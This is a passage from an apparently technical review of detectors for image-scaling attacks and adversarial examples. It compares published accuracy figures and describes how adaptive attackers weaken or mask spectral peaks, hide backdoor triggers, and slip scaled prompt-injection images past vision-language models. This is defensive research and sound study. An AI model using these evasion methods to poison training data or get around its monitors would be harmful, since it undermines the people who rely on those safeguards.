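The perfect score for peak distance is strong evidence that the method works on images like these, but it does not prove that the false alarm rate is zero. The test half contained only about 293 clean photographs, and a method with a true false alarm rate of 1% would still produce no false alarms on that many about one time in 20. The top three methods differ by only a few images, too few to justify preferring one to another.

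Accuracy depended heavily on how a method compared the images. SSIM worked better than PSNR after a repair, while PSNR worked better after shrinking and enlarging. This is probably because shrinking removes fine texture from clean photographs too, which can lower SSIM sharply even when the average pixel changes little. A repair leaves most pixels unchanged, so a clean photograph keeps its texture and its high SSIM.

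In TensorFlow, the two frequency methods that use predicted positions scored 100% whichever of the three types of scaling was used. Repair with PSNR was less reliable. With the median filter, its accuracy fell from 98.8% for nearest-neighbour scaling to 87.2% for bicubic. Bicubic scaling reads more pixels, so the filter has to replace more of a clean photograph, which makes the photograph look more suspicious. With SSIM instead of PSNR, accuracy fell only from 100% to 99.7%.

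Quiring and colleagues also combined four methods by majority vote: peak distance, peak spectrum, median repair with SSIM, and shrinking and enlarging with PSNR. The combination made no errors. Flagging an image when any one of the four methods flagged it also caught every attack, but raised the false alarm rate to 0.54%. Peak distance made no errors on its own, so voting showed no benefit in this test. It is meant to make evasion harder for an adaptive attacker.

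### The conflict with *Decamouflage*

In 2020, *Decamouflage* reported much better results for several of the methods that did poorly in 2023. The researchers made 1,000 attack images from one collection of photographs to set the thresholds and another 1,000 from a different collection, Caltech 256, to test the methods. A majority vote of the three methods (shrinking and enlarging, the minimum filter and peak counting) was 99.9% accurate. In a more realistic test, the researchers set the thresholds from clean images alone, and the vote was still 99.8% accurate.

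For the first version, the paper reports a hit rate of 100% but also reports that the vote missed 0.2% of attack images. These figures contradict each other, but the difference matters little in practice, because an accuracy of 99.9% means about two errors in 2,000 images.

The next table compares the accuracy of each method. The *Decamouflage* figures come from the version that used only clean images. Peak counting has a fixed threshold, and the figures for the other *Decamouflage* methods use the setting that aimed to flag 1% of clean images, as in 2023.

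| Method | *Decamouflage* | Quiring and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Shrink and enlarge, MSE | 99.5% | 98.5% |
| Shrink and enlarge, SSIM | 99.5% | 76.2% |
| Minimum filter, MSE | 98.4% | 64.7% |
| Minimum filter, SSIM | 99.2% | 85.2% |
| Peak counting | 98.9% | 50.0% |

The two studies nearly agree on shrinking and enlarging with MSE, but on little else. Both aimed for the same false alarm rate with the first four methods, so the choice of threshold does not explain the gaps between their results for those methods. The images are a more likely cause. The 2023 study used a wide range of photographs, ratios and shrinking methods, and it discarded unsuccessful attacks. *Decamouflage*'s test set included at least some failed attacks. When its researchers took images that their detector had missed and sent them to the Azure, Baidu and Tencent recognition services, the services did not recognise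 the target in most of them. Some of the images the detector caught may also have been poor attacks, with conspicuous changes that made them easier to catch.

In the test by Quiring and colleagues, peak counting had an accuracy of 50% and raised no false alarms, which means that it flagged no images, clean or altered. They attribute this failure to natural peaks like those of the radiator grille. Such peaks could cause false alarms, but they cannot explain why the method flagged nothing.

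The settings might explain the 50% accuracy. *Decamouflage* discards everything beyond a chosen distance from the centre of the spectrum. If that distance is less than 224 steps, the program discards every peak that an attack on a 224-pixel system must leave. The 50% may therefore reflect how the researchers configured the method more than it reflects peak counting in general. When they set the threshold from their own data instead, accuracy rose to 76.7%. That version better supports their main argument that a program should use the expected locations of the peaks.

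MSE and PSNR are equally good at detecting attack images, because PSNR is MSE converted to decibels. For example, *Decamouflage*'s MSE threshold of 1,714.96 for shrinking and enlarging corresponds to a PSNR of 15.8 dB, and both thresholds flag the same images. *Decamouflage* recommends MSE and rejects PSNR because the PSNR scores of clean and attack images overlapped heavily, but if MSE separates the two groups almost perfectly, PSNR must too.

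Quiring and colleagues suspect an integer overflow, a programming error in which a result is too large or too small for the number format that stores it. Image files usually store pixel values as 8-bit whole numbers, which range from 0 to 255. If a program subtracts 30 from 20 in this format, it gets 246 instead of −10, and if it squares 16, it gets 0 instead of 256. Errors like these would scramble the scores and make the two groups overlap. The MSE thresholds in *Decamouflage* are far above 255 and its MSE results are plausible, so such an overflow more likely affected its separate PSNR calculation. In the 2023 test, MSE and PSNR had identical accuracies, as they should.

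*Decamouflage* also rejects the histogram as a basis for detection, whereas the 2023 test found it 98.9% accurate. The two views are partly compatible, because a histogram works well when the source and target are unrelated photographs, but *Decamouflage* also considers attackers who make the two images' histograms match.

Quiring and colleagues tested the three detection methods in *Decamouflage* separately, but did not test the majority vote that combines them. The original peak counter flagged nothing in their tests, so the vote would have flagged an image only if both other methods did. One of these, the minimum filter, caught at most 72% of attack images, so the vote could have caught at most 72% too. That is far below the 99.8% accuracy that *Decamouflage* reports, although an adjusted peak counter might have raised this limit.

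The 2023 comparison is the better guide to these methods because it covers more kinds of scaling and excludes failed attacks. *Decamouflage* is better designed in one respect, because it set its thresholds on one collection of photographs and tested them on another. Quiring and colleagues used two halves of the same set, so their results do not show how well a threshold works on images from a different collection. Each group found that its own methods performed best.

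### Beyond the test images

The 2023 methods require the output size, and the spatial ones also require the shrinking method. The operator of a recognition service knows both, but someone who checks a public dataset may not know which models people will train on it. *Decamouflage* lists nine well-known image networks with only five input sizes between them, so a program could check each size in turn. However, five independent checks, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, would together flag about 4.9% of clean images. Vision-language models have a much wider range of input sizes.

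Checking only the predicted positions does not exclude every natural peak. JPEG compression can leave a faint grid with a spacing of eight pixels. Software that shrinks a 1792×1792 photograph to 224×224 reads the image at the same eight-pixel intervals, so the JPEG grid and a scaling attack would produce peaks in the same places. The attack's peaks would normally be much stronger, but heavy compression might reduce the difference. The published averages cover many scaling ratios and do not show how the detectors perform in this case.

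The photographs also leave out images that a real system might receive, such as screenshots, scanned documents and printed pictures. These can contain fine, regular patterns, so they might cause more false alarms than ordinary photographs. An operator who receives many such images would need to set the threshold using a sample of them.

No independent team appears to have repeated the 2023 comparison, although Quiring and colleagues released their code. The closest recent work concerns a different attack. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) describe ScaleGuard, a detector that checks whether an image's content stays consistent at different sizes. They developed it for images in which an image generator has blended written instructions into a busy texture such as foliage or woven cloth. A model can read the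 instructions when the image shrinks from 512×512 to 64×64 pixels, but not at full size.

Like the shrinking-and-enlarging method, ScaleGuard looks for pictures whose content changes with their size. The predicted-peak methods might miss these images, because the generator builds the text into the scene instead of altering a grid of pixels. Against a static attacker, ScaleGuard reduced the attack success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%, stopping about 60% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. It rejected none of the clean images used for comparison. The 60% figure is not a hit rate, because it leaves out altered images that would have failed to influence the model anyway.

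## When detectors of scaling attacks fail

The near-perfect scores in the 2023 comparison come from tests on static attacks that replace the whole shrunken picture. Quiring and colleagues also tested their detectors on fainter and smaller changes, and tested the two frequency methods against an attacker who knows how they work. No single method did well in every test.

### Faint overlays and local changes

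The table gives average accuracies for a whole-image change (a faint overlay at 30% opacity) and a local change (the 225-pixel black square). Half the images were clean, so a detector that flags nothing scores 50%.

| Method | Whole-image change | Faint overlay | Black square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak spectrum | 99.9% | 99.7% | 89.8% |
| Peak distance | 100% | 99.7% | 81.0% |
| Median repair, SSIM | 99.8% | 93.5% | 50.2% |
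| Shrink and enlarge, histogram | 98.9% | 92.5% | 50.4% |
| Random repair, SSIM | 98.5% | 78.3% | 50.0% |
| Shrink and enlarge, PSNR | 98.5% | 60% or less | 49.7% |
| Patches at full size | 96.5% | 60% or less | 76.4% |
| Patches after shrinking | 50.0% | 60% or less | 75.7% |

An overlay at 30% opacity cuts the squared differences to 9% of those for a full replacement. For two unrelated pictures with ordinary contrast, the mean squared error (MSE) falls from about 6,272 to 564. The detail that a clean photograph loses in shrinking and enlarging adds roughly 219 on average, for a total of about 783. Some clean photographs have an MSE above 783, so a detector with a threshold high enough to avoid flagging them also misses the overlay. *Decamouflage*, for example, used a threshold of about 1,715.

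Median repair with SSIM performs better. The researchers set its threshold from clean images, so its false alarm rate should be the same as before. At that rate, an accuracy of 93.5% implies that it detects about 87% of attacked images.

The frequency methods perform almost as well. The peaks are only 30% as strong, but they still stand out from the surrounding spectrum, which is enough for peak distance to work.

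Most spatial methods miss local changes because they calculate one score for the whole image. The black square covers 0.45% of the shrunken picture. On a photograph with an average brightness of 120 and a standard deviation of 56, it adds about 0.0045 × (120² + 56²), or 79, to the MSE, which is well below the average loss for clean photographs.

Quiring and colleagues therefore designed two methods that divide the image into patches. Both begin by repairing a copy of the image with the median filter. The first shrinks the image and the repaired copy, compares them patch by patch, and looks for a patch that matches much worse than average. The second compares them at full size, using only the pixels that the shrinking software reads. The first method fails when an attack changes the whole image, probably because every patch matches badly and none stands out.

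Judging from the accuracies for the black square, peak spectrum detected about 81% of attacks, peak distance 63%, and the patch methods 54% and 53%. Even the best method missed about one attack in five because such a small change leaves only weak peaks.

The best method also depends on how the system shrinks images. For TensorFlow's nearest-neighbour scaling, the full-size patch method was slightly more accurate than peak spectrum, at 86.2% against 84.8%. For bicubic scaling, the full-size patch method's accuracy fell to 62.0%, while peak spectrum's rose to 93.5%. An attack on bicubic scaling has to alter more pixels, which strengthens the peaks. Repair filters, however, are less reliable with bicubic scaling, as they were for whole-image changes.

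### Other hidden patterns

The black square is a *trigger*, the pattern that sets off a backdoor in a trained model. Quiring and colleagues also tried a black circle and a rainbow-coloured square. The accuracy of peak spectrum fell from 93.0% on the circle to 78.8% on the rainbow square, and that of peak distance fell from 87.8% to 68.4%. Both patch methods were about 68% accurate on the rainbow square.

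The circle was easier to find mainly because it was larger, at 305 pixels. When the researchers made it smaller, the results came close to those for the black square. They attribute the poor results for the rainbow square to its mixed colours, which produce weaker peaks. The rainbow square brightens some pixels and darkens others, so their contributions to a peak partly cancel, whereas the black square darkens nearly everything it covers and the changes add up.

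For the rainbow square, the hit rate for peak spectrum works out to about 59%, not the three in four that the paper reports.

A defender will not usually know which trigger to expect. The researchers therefore calibrated each method with one trigger and tested it on another, which changed the accuracy by no more than one percentage point. They attribute this to the positions of the peaks, which don't depend on the trigger's shape or location. A large change was also unlikely because the thresholds came from clean images, so a different trigger could affect only a few other settings, such as the size of the area examined around each peak. A defender can therefore set up the detector without knowing the trigger, but a trigger with weak peaks remains hard to find.

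### The wrong scaling set-up

All these results assume the detector uses the correct output size. Suppose an 896×896 image hides a picture meant for a 224×224 system, but the person checking it assumes an output of 299×299. The attack's peaks lie 224 steps apart, while the detector looks for them 299 steps from the centre. The nearest real peak is 75 steps from there, far outside the five-step margin that peak spectrum examines.

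Shrinking and enlarging fails in this case too. With nearest-neighbour scaling, the attacker has altered every fourth pixel in every fourth row, but a 299×299 copy is made from roughly every third pixel in every third row. These two sets of pixels seldom coincide, so only about one pixel in 16 of the copy comes from the hidden picture, and the rest still show the source image.

The spatial methods also need to use the same scaling algorithm as the model's software. If the checker uses area scaling but the model's software uses nearest-neighbour, the checker's copy will contain only a faint trace of the target, while the model receives the full target. A repair filter set up for the wrong algorithm or size may leave altered pixels in place and replace clean ones.

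The two frequency methods need only the output size, so they are more practical for checking a public dataset, where the method that will later be used to shrink the images is unknown. But they are also the methods that adaptive attackers have beaten.

### Weakening or masking the peaks

An attacker who knows where a detector looks for peaks can weaken those peaks or add others that mask them. Quiring and colleagues tested weakening against peak spectrum and masking against peak distance. They varied the strength of each adjustment, and the table shows one setting for each.

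| Attack | Detector | Accuracy | Approximate hit rate | Attack success rate | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-image, unadjusted | Peak spectrum | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 23.5 dB |
| Whole-image, peaks weakened | Peak spectrum | 63.1% | 45% | 83.7% | 18.0 dB |
| Whole-image, peaks masked | Peak distance | 61.9% | 43% | 99.3% | 19.4 dB |
| Local, unadjusted | Peak spectrum | 87.1% | 81% | 77.6% | 43.7 dB |
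| Local, peaks weakened | Peak spectrum | 48.5% | 23% | 77.4% | 34.4 dB |
| Local, peaks masked | Peak distance | 33.0% | 0% | 82.7% | 22.8 dB |

Some of the accuracies are below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because this test did not use equal numbers of clean and attack images. The lowest accuracy for whole-image attacks on peak spectrum, at the strongest setting, was 33.37%, exactly what a detector would score if it flagged nothing in a set of 293 clean and 585 attack images. The hit rates in the table assume this mix. For the unadjusted local attack, the same calculation gives 81%, matching the earlier test that used equal numbers.

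Quiring and colleagues note that at the strongest setting a defender could invert the threshold and raise the accuracy to 66.63%. But a detector that flagged every image would get the same accuracy, with a false alarm rate of 100%. A defender might do better to flag images whose spectrum is unusually weak where peaks are expected, since completely removing a peak leaves a gap, but Quiring and colleagues did not test this.

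For whole-image attacks, weakening the peaks to evade detection nearly doubled the average change to the source image, from a root-mean-square (RMS) change of about 17 levels to 32. The images also lost brightness and contrast, and the model received a mixture of source and target. About 55% of these images escaped detection and 83.7% succeeded, so between 39% and 55% did both.

The success rates may overstate how well the attacks work, because the researchers counted a whole-image attack as successful if the classifier's five best guesses matched those for the unadjusted attack image. Attacks might fail more often against a model that acts only on its best guess. No people judged the adjusted images, so it is unclear how many a viewer would notice.

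Weakening the peaks has much smaller drawbacks for the attacker when the change is local. The detector's hit rate fell from 81% to 23%, while the attack's success rate stayed at about 77%. The RMS change rose from 1.7 levels to about 5, but the researchers saw no significant loss of visual quality. The peaks of a small change are already weak, so an attacker has less to remove.

Masking barely reduced the success of whole-image attacks, but it raised the RMS change for local ones to about 18 levels, roughly as much as replacing the whole picture without any adjustment. The strength of the added peaks depends on the source image, not the size of the hidden change, so a small trigger needs as much masking as a large picture. Masking also made the local attack slightly more successful, perhaps because the researchers retrained the model on the adjusted images each time and it learned to react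 to the added pattern as well as the black square.

### JPEG compression

Saving an attack image as a JPEG is a cruder way to weaken the peaks, and people may do it without meaning to evade detection. JPEG compression discards fine detail, which is where the peaks lie, but it also damages the pixels that carry the hidden picture.

When an attack changes the whole image, JPEG compression reduces the attack's success rate far more than the detectors' accuracy. In Quiring and colleagues' tests, a JPEG quality setting of 50 cut the success rate to 24.3%, but the peak spectrum detector was still 96.1% accurate and the peak distance detector 99.2%. Even light compression, at a setting of 90, reduced the success rate to 84.6%.

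Local changes survive compression better. When the compression setting dropped from 90 to 50, the backdoor's success rate fell only from 77.0% to 74.0%, while the accuracy of peak spectrum fell from 84.8% to 70.9%. If the mix of images was the same as in the other adaptive tests, the hit rate fell from about 78% to 57% for peak spectrum and from about 59% to 38% for peak distance. The backdoor may have remained effective because the model learned the trigger from compressed images.

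### Do spatial methods withstand adaptation?

Quiring and colleagues conclude that spatial methods withstand adaptive attacks "by design". They base this on an argument about enlargement and on their group's earlier tests of the repair filters, and did not test it with a new attack.

The first argument is that shrinking an image can ignore most of its pixels, but enlarging one generally uses every pixel several times. The researchers checked this in the code of OpenCV, Pillow and TensorFlow. If the shrunken image shows the target, the enlarged copy must show it too, and the attacker has no unused pixels in which to hide something else.

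This is a good reason to expect the file and its enlarged copy to differ, but the detector also has to measure that difference. Quiring and Rieck had already shown in 2020 that an attacker can exploit a weak measure. They adjusted the target's range of brightness to resemble the source's, so that the file and its enlarged copy had similar histograms even though the pictures differed. In their tests with faint overlays, this significantly lowered the hit rates of both the histogram and colour-scattering checks and only slightly affected the success of the poisoning. The match was imperfect, so they let the attacker make many candidate images and keep the ones with the best scores.

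Quiring and colleagues account for this weakness by recommending PSNR, which compares every pixel and does not discard the information that the earlier attack exploited. But PSNR is among the measures that fail on faint overlays and local changes. An attacker who wants to poison training data could get past it with either variant, without any new technique. The argument therefore supports shrinking and enlarging with PSNR only for attacks that replace the whole picture with something quite different.

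The second argument is that a detector based on a repair filter is as hard to evade as the filter. In the group's 2020 tests, the median filter blocked adaptive attacks until the attacker could change about 40% of the pixels around each pixel the software reads. Changing even 20% left clear traces of tampering.

Those tests measured prevention, and evading a detector might take fewer changes than making the target image survive the filter. The attacker needs only to make the file and its repaired copy similar enough to pass the detector's threshold. The earlier results suggest that evasion is difficult for whole-image attacks, but they do not show how far an attacker could lower the hit rate.

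Quiring and colleagues acknowledge that dividing an image into patches to detect local changes may introduce a new weakness, because an attacker could spread a trigger over several patches so that none stands out. They did not test this because it would require a new kind of trigger.

Zhao and colleagues tested a related detector, ScaleGuard, against attackers who had one round to adapt to it, though the attack was of a different kind. ScaleGuard checks for images whose content changes with size. Without the detector, the original attacks succeeded 61.4% of the time and the adapted ones 42.5%. With it, the adapted attacks succeeded 15.0% of the time. One round is a limited test, since a determined attacker could keep trying.

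The 2023 comparison also excluded attacks that combine scaling with an adversarial example, because these depend on a particular model. Gao and colleagues found that most existing scaling defences fail when an attack also exploits the model.

### Combining detectors

Quiring and colleagues recommend using both frequency and spatial methods, since the frequency methods find more static attacks and the spatial methods may be harder to evade. The next table shows how several combinations performed on static attacks with the black square. The two-method combination uses peak spectrum and the full-size patch method. The three-method combination adds peak distance, and the four-method combination also adds the other patch method.

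| Rule | Accuracy | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak spectrum alone | 89.8% | 81% | 1.1% |
| Either of two methods | 92.0% | 86.0% | 2.0% |
| Majority of three | 84.8% | 69.7% | 0% |
| Any of three | 91.7% | 86.5% | 3.2% |
| Majority of four | 86.4% | 72.7% | 0% |
| Any of four | 91.1% | 87.1% | 4.9% |

Flagging every image that either method flags raises the hit rate by about five percentage points and nearly doubles the false alarm rate. A defender could get almost the same result by using only peak spectrum with a looser threshold. At a false alarm rate of 1.85%, peak spectrum alone was 91.76% accurate, which implies a hit rate of about 85%.

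The gain is small because the two methods tend to miss the same images. The patch method caught about 54% of all the attacks, but only about 28% of those that peak spectrum missed. One possible reason is that a black square on an already dark part of a photograph changes little, leaving little for either method to detect.

The case for combining methods is therefore stronger against adaptive attackers, who would have to evade both kinds, but Quiring and colleagues did not test any combination against such attackers. If an attacker weakened the peaks of a local change without affecting the patch method, the two-method combination should still catch at least 54% of attacks, compared with 23% for peak spectrum alone. But the same adjustment might make the patch method more or less effective.

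Two of the three combined methods look for peaks, so an attacker who evaded both would defeat a majority vote even if the third, the patch method, flagged the image. Flagging an image when any one method flags it avoids this problem but produces more false alarms.

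## Software that detects small perturbations

An image-scaling attack has to change the pixels that the shrinking software reads, so a detector set to the right output size can check those pixels. In a small perturbation aimed at a model, the attacker can change every pixel or only a few, so a detector has no fixed set of pixels to check. The most effective pattern depends on the photograph, the model and the wrong label the attacker wants. Shrinking the image doesn't expose the attack either, because the small version still looks like the original to a person.

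The change is also fainter. Attacks are usually limited to changing each pixel value by at most 8 levels, which makes the root-mean-square (RMS) change less than half that of an average whole-image scaling attack. Ordinary texture in a photograph often varies by more than 8 levels. Researchers have therefore looked for less direct signs of tampering, mainly in four ways.

### Comparing answers before and after simplifying the image

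Attackers tune a perturbation closely to the model, so removing some detail from the image often ruins its effect, while a clean photograph usually keeps its label after the same change. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) used this difference to detect altered images. Their program runs the model on the image and on simplified copies of it, and flags the image if the outputs differ too much.

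"Feature Squeezing" describes three ways to simplify images: using fewer shades of each colour, replacing each pixel with the median of a small window, and averaging similar patches from different parts of the picture. The most extreme version of the first method makes every pixel black or white. An attacker who raises a dark pixel from 30 to 100 then achieves nothing, because both values become black.

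A classifier gives each label a probability. With $p_k$ for the probability of label $k$ in the original file and $q_k$ for its probability in the simplified copy, the score is

$$s = \sum_k |p_k - q_k|$$

The score runs from 0, when the two answers are identical, to 2, when the model gives a different label 100% probability each time. If there are several simplified copies, the program uses the highest score. The table shows an invented example with three labels.

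| Image | Cat, dog, fox in the file | Cat, dog, fox after simplifying | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photograph of a cat | 0.92, 0.05, 0.03 | 0.88, 0.08, 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Blurry clean photograph of a cat | 0.55, 0.40, 0.05 | 0.35, 0.60, 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Cat altered so that the model sees a dog | 0.04, 0.93, 0.03 | 0.81, 0.15, 0.04 | 1.56 |

For ImageNet photographs, Xu and colleagues used a threshold of about 1.21, which would flag only the altered cat. The blurry photograph would pass, even though simplifying it changes the model's best guess.

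They tested the method on up to eleven kinds of static attack, using ImageNet and two collections of much smaller pictures. MNIST contains 28×28-pixel handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains 32×32-pixel colour pictures in ten classes, such as trucks and airplanes. The hit rates below count only altered images that fooled the model. The last column comes from a comparison with another detector, for which the researchers used stricter thresholds.

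| Pictures | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Hit rate with a stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.2% | 4.0% | 78.8%, at 0.4% false alarms |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.5% | 4.9% | 61.9%, at 1.3% false alarms |
| ImageNet | 85.9% | 8.3% | not given |

On CIFAR-10, the detector performed below these averages against one of the oldest and simplest attacks, which computes the whole perturbation in a single step. It caught only 21% of that attack's successful images. Xu and colleagues suspect that the attack's larger changes remain after the simplification.

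The evidence on adaptive attackers is mixed. Xu and colleagues report that another team, He and colleagues, evaded an earlier version of the detector every time. When Xu's team tried the same attack on their own version with MNIST digits, it succeeded in 68% of cases if any wrong label counted, and in 44% or 24% if the attacker needed a particular one. Many of the resulting digits looked suspicious or unreadable. When no pixel could change by more than 30% of the full range, the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time.

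This result probably doesn't carry over to photographs. Digits are nearly black and white, so a detector can simplify them drastically without changing the model's answer. The black-and-white filter, which did well on digits, caught 1.3% of successful attacks on CIFAR-10. He et al. attacked a detector that used two of the three kinds of simplification, and had similar success on CIFAR-10 and on digits.

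Xu and colleagues then varied the filter at random so that an attacker could not predict it. The attack's success rate on images of digits fell from 68% to 17%, but rose to about 47% when the attacker accounted for the randomness.

### Measuring unusual activations

A network processes an image in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. The later layers respond less to individual pixels and more to what the picture shows. An altered photograph of a cat may get the label "dog" but still produce activations that are unusual for a dog.

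One measure of how unusual they are is the *Mahalanobis distance*. Write $a$ for an image's activations, $\mu$ for the average activations of clean images with the same label, and $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix, which records how much the activations normally vary and how far they vary together:

$$D(a) = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(a-\mu)}$$

Suppose a layer has two unrelated activations. For clean images of dogs, the first averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and the second averages 4 with a standard deviation of 0.5. If an image has activations of 12 and 6, both are 2 above average, which is one standard deviation for the first and four for the second. The distance is √(1² + 4²), or about 4.1, nearly all of it from the second activation. The detector flags images whose distance exceeds a threshold.

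*Local intrinsic dimensionality*, another measure of this kind, uses the distances from an image to its nearest neighbours to estimate how many directions the activations around it spread out in. A third, *kernel density estimation*, measures how closely an image's activations resemble those of training images with the same label. It was one of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner (2017) tried to evade in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*.

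Kernel density estimation caught static attacks on images of digits but failed on CIFAR-10, where 80% of the altered images looked more typical of their wrong label than the originals did of their right one.

### Training a separate detector

Another approach is to train a network on many clean and altered images so that it learns to tell them apart. Carlini and Wagner tested three versions. The first adds an "adversarial" class to the classifier's ordinary labels. The second trains a separate network to sort images into clean and altered. The third attaches a small detecting network to the classifier's inner layers, so that it learns from activations instead of pixels.

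None of these versions requires anyone to specify in advance what a perturbation looks like. However, the developer has to supply examples of attacks, and the detector may learn patterns specific to the software that generated them.

### Looking for traces in the spectrum

Perturbations can also leave traces in an image's frequency spectrum. If neighbouring pixels change independently, the perturbation adds roughly equal strength across the spectrum. Clean photographs have little strength away from the spectrum's centre, so the addition should be easiest to notice there. A detector can measure the total strength of the outer spectrum and compare it with the range for clean photographs.

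A strong outer spectrum is a much vaguer clue than the peaks of a scaling attack, which have predictable positions. A sharp photograph of gravel also has a strong outer spectrum, and attackers don't have to use fine detail.

A related method uses principal component analysis (PCA) to describe an image as a sum of patterns learned from a collection of pictures, instead of a sum of waves. The first patterns capture the most common differences between pictures, while the last ones hardly occur in clean pictures. Hendrycks and Gimpel, whose detector was also among the ten, found that the last patterns were stronger in adversarial examples than in clean pictures.

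### The ten detectors of 2017

Carlini and Wagner took their ten detectors from seven papers, most of which had tested them against older, weaker attacks. They first tried a stronger attack without adjusting it to any detector. This attack searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. Six of the ten detectors did significantly worse against it than the original papers had suggested. The table gives some of the results, with d′ where both rates are available.

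| Detector | Pictures | Hit rate, older attacks | Hit rate, stronger attack | False alarm rate, stronger attack | d′, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class | MNIST | nearly 100% | 98.5% | not given | – |
| Extra class or separate network | CIFAR-10 | not given | 70% | 40% | 0.8 |
| Network attached to inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 99% | 81% | 28% | 1.5 |
| PCA of inner layers, first stage | CIFAR-10 | 80%, on ImageNet | 56% | 40% | 0.4 |

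They then adapted the attack to each detector, and all ten failed. The trained detectors offered the least protection. With the extra class, the attack still succeeded on every digit, and the average change grew by only 10%. The network attached to inner layers forced a 34% increase, but the changes remained tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual in this research, the RMS change rose from about 0.8 to about 1.0 levels out of 255.

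Keeping the trained detector secret made little difference. In one test, the attacker knew how the defender had built the extra-class detector but had to train a substitute on different pictures. Attacks on the substitute fooled the real system 98% of the time, the same rate as with no detector, and the average change to the pictures was only 4% larger.

The most resistant detector used *dropout*, which switches off random parts of the network. The detector runs the network about 30 times and flags an image if the answers vary too much. On CIFAR-10 it caught 95% of images from the stronger static attack. The adapted attack fooled it 98% of the time but needed changes about five times as large. Their RMS was about 5 levels, on the same assumption about pixel values. Carlini and Wagner call even these changes "entirely imperceptible", though they did not test this on viewers.

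The researchers' first attempt to adapt the attack to dropout failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. They found that they had set up the search incorrectly and fixed it. If they had stopped after the first attempt, the detector would have seemed to withstand an adaptive attacker most of the time.

The MNIST images of handwritten digits also made the original tests misleading. Each digit sits inside a black border, and the last PCA patterns consist almost entirely of border pixels. These patterns were stronger in adversarial examples because typical attacks made the border slightly brighter. Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector therefore detected a peculiarity of MNIST rather than a general property of adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference.

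They recommended testing detectors on more than just images of digits, testing them against strong attacks adapted to the detector, and reporting the share of altered images detected at a false alarm rate of 1%.

### Adaptive tests that were too weak

Researchers largely accepted the advice about adaptive attacks. The share of new defences tested with them rose from almost none in 2017 to about a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To see whether this had solved the problem, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences. Some were detectors, and others were meant to classify altered images correctly. Their attacks at least partly defeated all thirteen defences, and all but one of the teams behind them confirmed that the attacks worked.

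One of the detectors adds random noise to an image and checks how much the model's scores shift. Its developers claimed that it caught 71.4% of CIFAR-10 images altered by up to 8 levels. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 0%, which made the detector more likely to flag a clean image than an altered one.

The detector had seemed to work because standard attacks produce images with unusual properties. Some attacks stop as soon as the label changes, so a little noise can change it back. Others continue until the model is abnormally confident in the wrong label. Both kinds of image are easy to detect, but an altered image can fool the model without having either property. The detector was relying on traits that common attack software happens to produce, as a trained detector might.

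Another defence combined several networks with a detection step. Its developers' attacks had little success because the system was too complicated for them to search effectively. Tramèr and colleagues concentrated their attack on the parts that mattered, and fooled the classifier and the detection step simultaneously on every CIFAR-10 image.

A system with a separate detector for each class did better. Its developers had trained the detectors on adversarial examples and tested them with a sensible adaptive attack, and Tramèr and colleagues initially expected it to withstand their attacks. At a false alarm rate of 5%, their improved attack lowered one version's accuracy under attack from 30% to 11% and another's from 55% to 37%. They thought a much larger drop was unlikely, so the system did provide some protection. However, developers could get more than 37% without a detector by using *adversarial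 training*, which teaches an ordinary classifier the correct labels of adversarial examples.

A detector that passes an adaptive test has withstood only a particular attack, which may have failed because the tester had limited skill or made limited effort. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that testers cannot automate adaptive testing, because each defence needs an attack designed for it.

### Why robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

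*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that anyone with a detector that withstands every change up to size $\varepsilon$ could, given unlimited computing time, build a classifier that withstands every change up to $\varepsilon/2$. This limits how much easier detection can be than classification, even though a detector only has to flag an altered image, while a classifier has to label it correctly.

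Here a detector is a system that either rejects an image or gives it a label. The argument has four premises:

1. The detector accepts the clean image $x$ and gives it the correct label, $y$.
2. It either rejects or labels as $y$ every image within a distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$.
3. The measure of distance obeys the triangle inequality, which means that a detour through a third image is never shorter than the direct route.
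4. The attacker has turned $x$ into an altered image, $\hat{x}$, at a distance of at most $\varepsilon/2$.

The new classifier receives only $\hat{x}$. If the detector accepts it, the classifier uses the detector's label. Otherwise, the classifier searches the images within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ until it finds one that the detector accepts, and uses that image's label.

To prove that the answer is always $y$, start with the case where the detector accepts $\hat{x}$. By premise 2, its label is $y$. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, the search must still find something, because the clean image $x$ lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different image first. Call it $x'$. By the triangle inequality,

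$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon$$

So $x'$ is also within $\varepsilon$ of the clean image. Since the detector accepts it, premise 2 again guarantees the label $y$.

For example, a detector that withstands every change of up to 8 levels on 90% of images would yield a classifier that is right on at least 90% of images after any change of up to 4 levels. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

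Tramèr also proved the reverse. Given a classifier that withstands changes of $\varepsilon/2$, a detector can reject any image if the classifier gives a different label to some image within $\varepsilon/2$ of it. If an attacker has moved a picture by up to $\varepsilon$, the halfway point is within $\varepsilon/2$ of both the original and the altered version. The classifier labels that halfway image correctly, so the detector rejects the altered version if the classifier mislabels it. The detector also rejects clean images on which the classifier is not robust.

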